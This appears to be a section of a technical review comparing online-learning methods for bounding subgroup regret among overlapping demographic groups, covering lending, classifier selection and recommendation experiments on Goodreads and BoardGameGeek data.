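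The crossing points that involve the fixed schedule are imprecise because its factor contains the sixth root of the group's share. If the constant in one bound is twice the constant in the other, the crossing between the fixed schedule and separate learners moves by a factor of 2^6, or 64. A lender with three groups can safely conclude that the fixed schedule is better for a group that makes up half of its applicants, and that separate learners are better for one that makes up a ten-thousandth. For a group that makes up one or two per cent, the formulas do not show which is better.

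### A million applicants

The table gives the bounds for a million applicants. The figure in brackets is the number of excess mistakes per hundred members, and an asterisk marks a bound at least as large as the group.

| Method | 500,000 members | 10,000 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learners, 3 groups | 12,600 (2.5) | 928 (9.3) | 43 (43) |
| Separate learners, 10 groups | 63,500 (12.7) | 4,680 (47) | 217* (217) |
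| Fixed schedule, 3 or 10 groups | 7,070 (1.4) | 1,000 (10) | 100* (100) |
| Adaptive phases, 3 groups | 56,400 (11.3) | 3,000 (30) | 95 (95) |
| Adaptive phases, 10 groups | 188,000 (37.6) | 10,000* (100) | 316* (316) |
| Smallest-group rate, 3 groups | 7,120 (1.4) | 524 (5.2) | 24 (24) |
| Smallest-group rate, 10 groups | 8,140 (1.6) | 599 (6.0) | 28 (28) |

With three groups, the fixed schedule has the lowest bound for the group of 500,000. Among the original three methods, separate learners have the lowest bound for the other two groups, but their lead over the fixed schedule for the group of 10,000 is only 7 per cent, far smaller than the difference the constants could make. With ten groups, the fixed schedule has the lowest bound of the original three for both larger groups, and none of the three guarantees anything for the group of 100.

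With the constants included, as in the earlier calculation for ten groups, the smallest-group bound guarantees nothing to groups of fewer than about 270 people. Its rate appears to protect even the group of 100 only because the table ignores constants.

### Well-represented groups

If a group always makes up the same share of applicants, the fixed schedule's penalty factor stays constant as the horizon grows. The factor is 1.1 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, 1.5 for a tenth, 2.2 for a hundredth and 4.6 for a ten-thousandth. If a lender lists 20 groups, each with at least a tenth of the applicants, the fixed schedule's factor is at most 1.5 for every group, while the general formula for separate learners gives about 100. Such populations benefit most from a shared schedule, because they avoid the exponential and the horizon term has little effect on them.

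The earlier example of 20,000 applicants divided evenly by sex, ethnic group and age band is such a population. Its 11 groups have the following penalty factors, using the number of intersections that actually occur for separate learners:

| Group | Members | Separate learners | Fixed schedule | Smallest-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, or men | 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| One age band | 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
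| One ethnic group | 4,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Suppose the lender adds the 200 residents of a remote district as a twelfth group, and they are spread over all 40 intersections. With the fixed schedule, the other groups' factors do not change, but the district's factor is 2.2 and its bound is 37 excess mistakes per hundred members, so the horizon weakens the guarantee only for the smallest group. With separate learners, every intersection splits in two, so the factor for women rises from 2.7 to 3.4, and the district's bound is 58 per hundred. With the smallest-group rate, the factor rises by about one per cent for everyone, and the district's bound is 23 per hundred.

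The same pattern appears in the number of applicants needed to bring a group's bound down to a given level, say five excess mistakes per hundred members. With the fixed schedule, a group that makes up half of all applicants needs about 11,300 members, or about 22,600 applicants in total. A group that makes up one per cent needs 80,000 members, or eight million applicants. Either group would need only 8,000 members if the groups did not overlap and each had its own learner, and about 17,200 with the smallest-group rate and ten groups on the list.

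The fixed schedule is also the easiest to run, since it does not require knowing the group sizes. A lender has little reason to use one of the more complicated methods unless it wants to protect a rare group.

### Rare groups in the choice of a classifier

A related problem shows the same dependence on a group's share. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an organization that wants to find the best of several ready-made classifiers while using them. For each arriving person, who belongs to one of two groups, the organization picks a classifier, sees its prediction and later learns the true outcome. A classifier's score is its accuracy, minus any cost of using it, minus λ times its parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The weight λ expresses how much the organization cares about parity.

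The method is Thompson sampling. The learner keeps probability distributions over each classifier's accuracy and its rate of positive predictions in each group. It draws one value from every distribution, computes each classifier's score from these values and uses the classifier with the highest score. Classifiers the learner is uncertain about sometimes receive a high draw, so it keeps trying them until it knows more.

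The part of the regret bound that comes from the parity gap grows as λ/√π_min, where π_min is the smaller group's share of the population. It becomes about seven times as large if that share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The share matters because the learner chooses a classifier without regard to who arrives next. Among n people for whom it uses a given classifier, only about π_min · n belong to the smaller group, and the error in estimating a rate for that group shrinks as one over the square root of that number. The fixed schedule also selects people without regard to their groups, and for a given horizon its bound per member is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share.

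Kher and colleagues tested this dependence by reweighting seven real data sets so that the smaller group's share ranged from 50 per cent down to 1 per cent. Reweighting also changes how good each classifier is, so they added an artificial data set in which classifier quality stays the same. For each setting, they averaged 10,000 runs of 50,000 rounds. Regret rose as the smaller group became rarer, apart from a small dip on two data sets when its share was 20 per cent. This agrees with the direction of the bound, but the rise alone does not establish a square-root relationship.

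Thompson sampling had significantly lower regret than all three competing methods in 37 of the 56 settings. The main exceptions were on three data sets, where a much cruder method did better when the smaller group was rare. That method picks a classifier at random in a tenth of all rounds and otherwise uses the one that looks best. When the smaller group's share was 1 per cent, it included only 500 people in 50,000 rounds, and no method had converged by the end.

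The regret in this study measures the score of a single classifier for everyone, not subgroup regret. A classifier can have a small parity gap while making many mistakes on both groups. The study is relevant to subgroup regret because it isolates the statistical difficulty of learning about a rare group from data collected without regard to group membership.

### Collecting more data from small groups

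The remedy is to collect data from small groups at a higher rate. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) work out how much higher in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*. In their setting, an experimenter tries n treatments on T people and then recommends one treatment for each of several disjoint subpopulations. The loss is how far the recommended treatments fall short of the best ones on average, with each subpopulation weighted by its share p.

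If a fraction q of the trials is in a given subpopulation, the shortfall there is of order √(n/(qT)). The experimenter should therefore minimize the sum of p/√q over all subpopulations. At the minimum, moving a trial from one subpopulation to another brings no gain, so p/q^(3/2) is the same for all of them, which makes q proportional to p^(2/3).

The loss from limited information in a group is proportional to the group's size divided by the square root of the number of observations. This holds for a pay-for-feedback learner that has a single group and buys T_g^(2/3) outcomes, and for the smallest-group rate when groups are disjoint.

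For a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent, the rule gives the minority 19 per cent of the trials. Compared with taking people in the order they arrive, this lowers the average loss by only 3 per cent, but the minority's shortfall shrinks by 27 per cent while the majority's grows by 5 per cent. So even an experimenter who cares only about the population average does better by oversampling the minority.

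The best allocation reduces the average loss more when there are many small groups. If one group makes up 90 per cent of the population and 100 others make up 0.1 per cent each, taking people as they come gives a loss 53 per cent higher than the best allocation. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that the ratio of these two losses can grow as the fourth root of the number of groups but no faster, and that the losses are equal when all groups are the same size.

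The experimenter can reach the best allocation without controlling every trial. In the example with a 10 per cent minority, choosing the subpopulation in about a tenth of the trials is enough. But this requires knowing each subpopulation's share. An experimenter who does not know the shares and never observes ordinary arrivals has to sample all subpopulations equally, and the guarantee is then no better than for taking people as they come. Shahverdikondori and colleagues therefore propose observing arrivals first and then choosing subpopulations. For long experiments, the loss from this method is of the same order as if the shares had been known from the start.

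They tested this method on film ratings from 14 groups defined by sex and age, with five films as the treatments. They compared two ways of choosing films within a group. With the better one, the average loss after 15,000 rounds was 0.0047 for taking people as they came, 0.0033 for the new method and 0.0031 when the shares were known. The new method had no advantage over taking people as they came after 2,500 rounds, and the confidence intervals overlap at 15,000, so its advantage on this data set is modest.

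A lender cannot choose who applies, but it can choose which applicants' outcomes to buy. This gives it control similar to the experimenter's, as long as enough members of the small group apply. The experimenter's problem is easier in one respect, because the subpopulations do not overlap. When groups overlap, members of a small group also belong to larger groups, which share the cost of the extra purchases.

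### Whether a majority helps or harms a minority

Under the fixed schedule, the upper bound on a minority's regret rises when more people from outside the minority apply, but the minority's actual regret might not. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) compares a minority's actual regret when an algorithm serves the whole population with its regret when the same algorithm serves the minority alone.

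Their main example is a navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95 per cent of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 per cent can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5 per cent can use either. The service therefore has a choice for only one driver in 400, always a member of the minority.

The service uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest value still plausible given the data. It tends to pick options it has rarely observed. When it serves everyone, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it tends to choose the bottom one for drivers who can use either. When it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge, so it tends to choose the top one for those drivers.

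If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence harms the minority, whose regret grows as √T when the service includes the majority and stays bounded when it does not. If the bottom bridge is faster, the results are reversed and the majority's presence helps. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two outcomes, because the data do not show in time which bridge is faster.

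The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. The bridges differ in value by 1/√T, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice and each loses at most 0.001, so the minority's total regret is at most about 2.5. The example shows that extra data from a majority can make decisions for a minority worse, but not that the harm is large in practice.

The harm also depends on very uniform data. Raghavan and colleagues show that it nearly vanishes if each person's options vary a little at random and the algorithm always picks the option that currently looks best. Up to logarithmic factors, the minority's regret is then no higher than under any other algorithm, whether that algorithm serves the minority alone or everyone. The result requires that a single linear formula predict outcomes for both groups, so it would not cover a lender whose groups need different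 rules.

The groups can also deliberately divide the work of exploration. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) studies groups that each choose one action per round, from lists that may overlap, and share the results. The aim is to keep the highest regret of any group low. Sharing does not help if the lists do not overlap, but if all groups have the same list, the highest regret falls by a factor of the square root of the number of groups, so four groups can halve it.

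Partial overlap can help much less. If on average N groups share each action, in any subset of the actions, and N is at least about √T, the highest regret is of order T^(2/3)/N^(1/3). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, halving the regret a group would have on its own could then take about 800 groups. This is because a group that explores an action for others incurs a large loss each time unless that action is nearly as good as its own best one.

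Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the burden. Blanchard and Goyal cite Baek and Farias's earlier result that standard algorithms can divide it arbitrarily unfairly. Baek and Farias proposed a bargaining solution that accounts for how much each group gains compared with learning separately. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) calculates which divisions of the burden are possible on a platform that matches players with options.

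## Experiments on real and simulated populations

A method can do much better on an actual population than its bound, and a method with a weaker bound can outperform one with a stronger bound. The main experiments on overlapping groups come from Acharya and colleagues, who worked with full feedback, and from Ling and Ziani, who simulated a recommendation platform.

### Regression with and without a learner for each group

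Acharya and colleagues tested the ridge regression version of their two-layer algorithm, adding a regression for a group containing everyone. The baseline was a single ridge regression trained on data from all earlier people. Both methods included group memberships as features, so the baseline could raise its prediction for all smokers by a fixed amount, but it could not give age or weight a different effect for smokers.

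They used three data sets, each in ten random orders:

- **Synthetic data.** Each of 100,000 people has 20 random features, one of three shapes and one of two colours. Each of these five groups has its own linear formula, and a person's true value combines the results of the two formulas that apply, for example by averaging them.
- **Medical costs.** The data cover 1,338 patients in 11 groups, defined by age, sex, smoking and body mass index (BMI).
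- **Adult income.** The data cover 49,531 people from the US census in 12 groups, defined by age, education, sex and race.

The total squared error over everyone, with the values to be predicted rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was as follows:

| Data | Best single formula in hindsight | Baseline | Two-layer algorithm | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, averaged values | 89.2 | 89.9 | 49.3 | 45% |
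| Medical costs | 12.1 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 34% |
| Adult income | 1,507 | 1,525 | 1,488 | 2.4% |

For the medical data, Acharya and colleagues report smaller figures: a loss of about 4.1 for the best linear formula and an improvement of about 1.9 over the baseline. These match the averages over the 11 groups and the whole population, counted as one more group. On the income data, the groups' best formulas are similar, so one formula fits them all fairly well and the improvement is small.

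The reported group sizes and regrets also show how much each group gained per member:

| Group | Members | Fall in squared error per 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: smokers | 274 | 13.1 |
| Medical: non-smokers | 1,064 | 0.9 |
| Medical: obese | 707 | 3.1 |
| Medical: healthy weight | 225 | 5.5 |
| Medical: underweight | 20 | 2.5 |
| Income: White | 42,441 | 0.76 |
| Income: Black | 4,694 | 0.72 |
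| Income: Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 0.76 |
| Income: Native American | 471 | 0.15 |
| Income: other race | 406 | 0.17 |

The gain per member did not consistently rise or fall with group size. Smokers gained 14 times as much per member as non-smokers and account for 79 per cent of the total improvement, though they are only a fifth of the patients. But the 20 underweight patients gained less than the average patient. In the income data, the two smallest racial groups gained about a fifth of the average, which is too small to distinguish from the variation between the ten orders. In the synthetic data, when a person's value was the average of the two results, the smallest shape group gained most per member and the largest gained least. When the value was the lower of the two results, the middle-sized group gained most.

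A small group seems to gain a lot when it needs a different formula from the majority and has enough members for the learner to estimate that formula. Smokers meet both conditions. In the income data, a few hundred people may be too few to estimate the coefficients for occupation, native country, marital status and several other features.

### Why regret was often negative

With averaged values, the algorithm's regret was about 0.7 for each shape, but −14.1 for green people and −1.8 for red people. It therefore predicted better for green people than the best linear formula for that group, even though it used only linear formulas.

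The algorithm could do so by treating members of the group differently, as in the lending example with rules C and D. It could follow the circles' learner for green circles and the squares' learner for green squares. Using the best formula for each shape would give a total loss of 47.1, while using the best formula for each colour would give 65.2. The algorithm's loss was 49.3, close to the figure for shapes, which suggests that it mostly followed the shapes' learners.

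The medical data fit the same explanation. The best formulas for each group have a combined loss of 6.5 when patients are divided by smoking status, 6.5 for the four BMI groups, 11.9 for the age groups, and 12.0 for the sexes. The algorithm's loss was 8.7, which is higher than the first two figures and lower than the last two. It had positive regret for every smoking and BMI group, and negative regret for every age group and both sexes.

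These results are for people arriving in random order, which is much easier than a sequence chosen by an adversary. In another run, Acharya and colleagues had all the red people arrive before the green ones. The baseline fitted its formula to red people and then predicted badly for green ones, with a regret of 0.6 on red people and 24.1 on green people. The two-layer algorithm had a regret of −15.5 on red people and −2.6 on green people. It also kept its advantage when the patients were sorted by age. These two orderings, one with a sudden change and the other with a gradual drift, are still mild tests of a guarantee that covers every possible sequence.

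The experiments do not test an obvious alternative, a separate regression for each intersection. The synthetic data have only six intersections, and with averaged values a single linear formula is exactly right within each one. The baseline had a regret of only 0.8 when learning one formula for all 100,000 people, so six separate regressions would probably have had a total loss of a few units instead of 49. The medical data are less suited to this approach because their 11 groups allow 48 intersections, with an average of 28 patients each.

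### Recommendations when most ratings stay hidden

Ling and Ziani make this comparison for their recommendation platform, which shows each user a slate of K items from a catalogue of n and receives the user's ratings of only those K. Unlike a lender with one-sided feedback, the platform receives some feedback in every round.

The earlier result about group-blind policies, which ignore everything about the current user, extends to slates of any size. The slate does not depend on who has arrived, so its expected value cannot exceed that of the best fixed slate for the whole population. If some group would do better with a different slate, the platform loses a constant amount per round on average, and its total regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. With slates of five items from a catalogue of 15, the loss can still be a third of the available value.

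The safest alternative is intersection fitting, which runs a separate learner for each intersection. Each learner uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. It gives every item a score,

average rating so far + V · √(2 ln τ / M),

where V is the highest possible rating, τ is the number of users from the intersection so far, and M is the number of them who were shown the item. It then shows the K items with the highest scores. The second term is a bonus that is large for items the learner has rarely shown, so it keeps trying them until it has enough ratings. If group g has T_g expected members in I_g intersections,

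regret of g ≤ V · [4√(2nK · I_g · T_g · ln(2T)) + 2nK · I_g].

Splitting a group multiplies the main term of its regret bound by the square root of the number of intersections, as it does with separate learners under full feedback.

The bound gives little information at the scale of the experiments. With 200,000 rounds, 15 items, slates of one item, and a group of 20,000 users spread over ten intersections, the bound is about 35,500 times the highest rating. But the group cannot lose more than 20,000 times the highest rating, even if every recommendation is worthless.

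Ling and Ziani also prove that for any policy there is a population in which the group's regret is at least (V/16e) · √T_g, where e is about 2.718. They compare two populations that differ only in whether the group's members like one item slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The platform can tell the populations apart only by showing members that item. With T_g members, it cannot reliably detect a difference of order 1/√T_g, so in one of the two populations it loses about that much per member. For the group of 20,000, this lower bound is only 3.3 times the highest rating. The proven bounds are therefore very far apart, and only experiments can narrow the range for a given population.

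### Sharing ratings between intersections

Ling and Ziani propose two methods that pool data. They keep a table of ratings for each group and one for everyone, instead of one for each intersection. With eight groups and 15 items, that is 135 averages instead of up to 3,840.

- **Inner–Outer UCB** has each of the user's groups propose a slate. The platform follows the group whose slate has the highest average score, and it records the ratings in that group's table only.
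- **Group–Item UCB** gives each item the highest score it has in any of the user's groups, so a slate can combine the favourites of several groups. It records each rating in the table that supplied the item's score.

For slates of one item, the two methods are identical. Neither has a regret guarantee, because a group's table reflects only the users for whom the platform used that table.

In the earlier example with groups A and B and items x and y, at least 8/9 of the ratings of x in A's table eventually come from users who belong only to A and give it the top rating of 1. A's average for x therefore stays near 8/9 or higher, while no table's average for y can exceed 3/5. So the methods keep recommending x to users in both groups, and group B's regret grows linearly.

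### Book clubs and board games

The two test populations differ in how the tastes of overlapping groups combine. The first uses the actual membership patterns of eight book clubs on Goodreads, but Ling and Ziani constructed the ratings. Each club mainly likes one genre, and someone in several clubs has the average of those clubs' tastes. The second population comes from the board game site BoardGameGeek, and its groups are nine game themes. A user belongs to a theme if they have rated at least five of its games and those games make up at least a fifth of their ratings. A game's expected rating is the actual average among users with the same combination of themes, and the simulation adds random variation.

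The main tests use 15 items, drawn at random from a catalogue of 72. The Goodreads simulation ran for 200,000 rounds and the BoardGameGeek simulations for 2 to 10 million, so regret is comparable only within each data set. The table gives average regret at the level of intersections, in rating points, from five runs:

| Data and slate size | Group-blind | Intersection fitting | Inner–Outer | Group–Item |
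|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 1 book | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads, 3 books | 1,970 | 813 | 516 | 54 |
| Goodreads, 5 books | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| BoardGameGeek, 1 game | 89,000 | 36,900 | 61,100 | 61,100 |
| BoardGameGeek, 3 games | 155,000 | 37,100 | 76,900 | 74,700 |
| BoardGameGeek, 5 games | 212,800 | 33,900 | 80,000 | 74,200 |

On Goodreads, pooling had less than a tenth of the regret of intersection fitting for single-book slates. Group–Item UCB kept this advantage for larger slates, and with five books its regret was indistinguishable from zero. Inner–Outer UCB did worse than intersection fitting with five books, perhaps because it has to take the whole slate from one club, while someone in two clubs would prefer a mixture. When the platform could choose from all 72 books, Inner–Outer UCB did better, with a regret of 621 against 2,742 for intersection fitting, which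 had to learn about every book separately in each intersection.

On BoardGameGeek, intersection fitting had about half the regret of the pooling methods. With all 72 games and slates of one, pooling had slightly more regret than ignoring groups (317,300 against 306,400).

With slates of five games, the pooling methods still had negative regret for the themes, because they did better than the best fixed slate for each theme. But on intersections, their regret was more than twice that of intersection fitting. A platform can therefore exceed the standard for every listed group and still serve many combinations of groups much worse than it could.

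Ling and Ziani attribute the contrast between the data sets to how tastes combine. This is plausible, but they partly built the result into the data. Averaging club tastes makes a club's ratings informative about all its members. In the board game data, they removed games that nearly everyone likes and accepted an intersection's average rating of a game even if it came from a single user. Chance differences between a few raters then count as differences in taste, which favours separate learners. The BoardGameGeek simulations also ran for at least ten times as many rounds, which helps the method that learns most slowly.

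The size of the bonus may also have hurt intersection fitting on Goodreads. Suppose an intersection has had 800 users, so its learner has shown each of the 15 books about 53 times. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 53 ratings is typically wrong by about 0.14 points. But the bonus is still about four points, because the formula scales it to the highest rating, 8. The learner therefore keeps showing poor books long after there are enough ratings to identify them. A smaller bonus would probably help separately fitted learners most, because each has so little data.

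Ling and Ziani's plotted curves each show a single run, but the five repeated runs usually differ by less than 5 per cent of total regret. The repetitions vary only who arrives and how they rate, so they do not show how much the results depend on which 15 items the random draw selected.

### The missing test for lenders

Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment with any of the three methods Blum and Lykouris proposed for limited feedback. Acharya and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, as far as they knew, nobody had implemented the earlier algorithms for subgroup regret, and they studied limited feedback only in theory. Intersection fitting resembles Blum and Lykouris's separate learners, but the platform never has to pay to see an outcome, and its users come from a fixed population.

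Existing experiments on lending with one-sided feedback do not measure subgroup regret. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) compares several algorithms on data sets that include credit card defaults and census incomes, with 25 runs of 2,500 steps for each. Its main measure is cumulative regret over all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rises by one when the applicant repays a loan, falls by one after a default and stays the same after a refusal. The aim is to keep groups equal over time, for example in accuracy, rather than to match the best rule for each group.

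In a direct test on the income data, the fixed schedule would obtain about 1,350 of the 49,531 outcomes, but only about 13 of the 471 from Native Americans. In its basic form, the smallest-group rate would obtain about 60 from this group. Separate learners would obtain about 140 if the group's members were spread evenly over its 12 possible intersections. Even with all 471 outcomes, the two-layer algorithm had no measurable advantage over a single regression for this group. A useful test would therefore need a larger data set, or small groups whose best rules differ as clearly as those of smokers and non-smokers.
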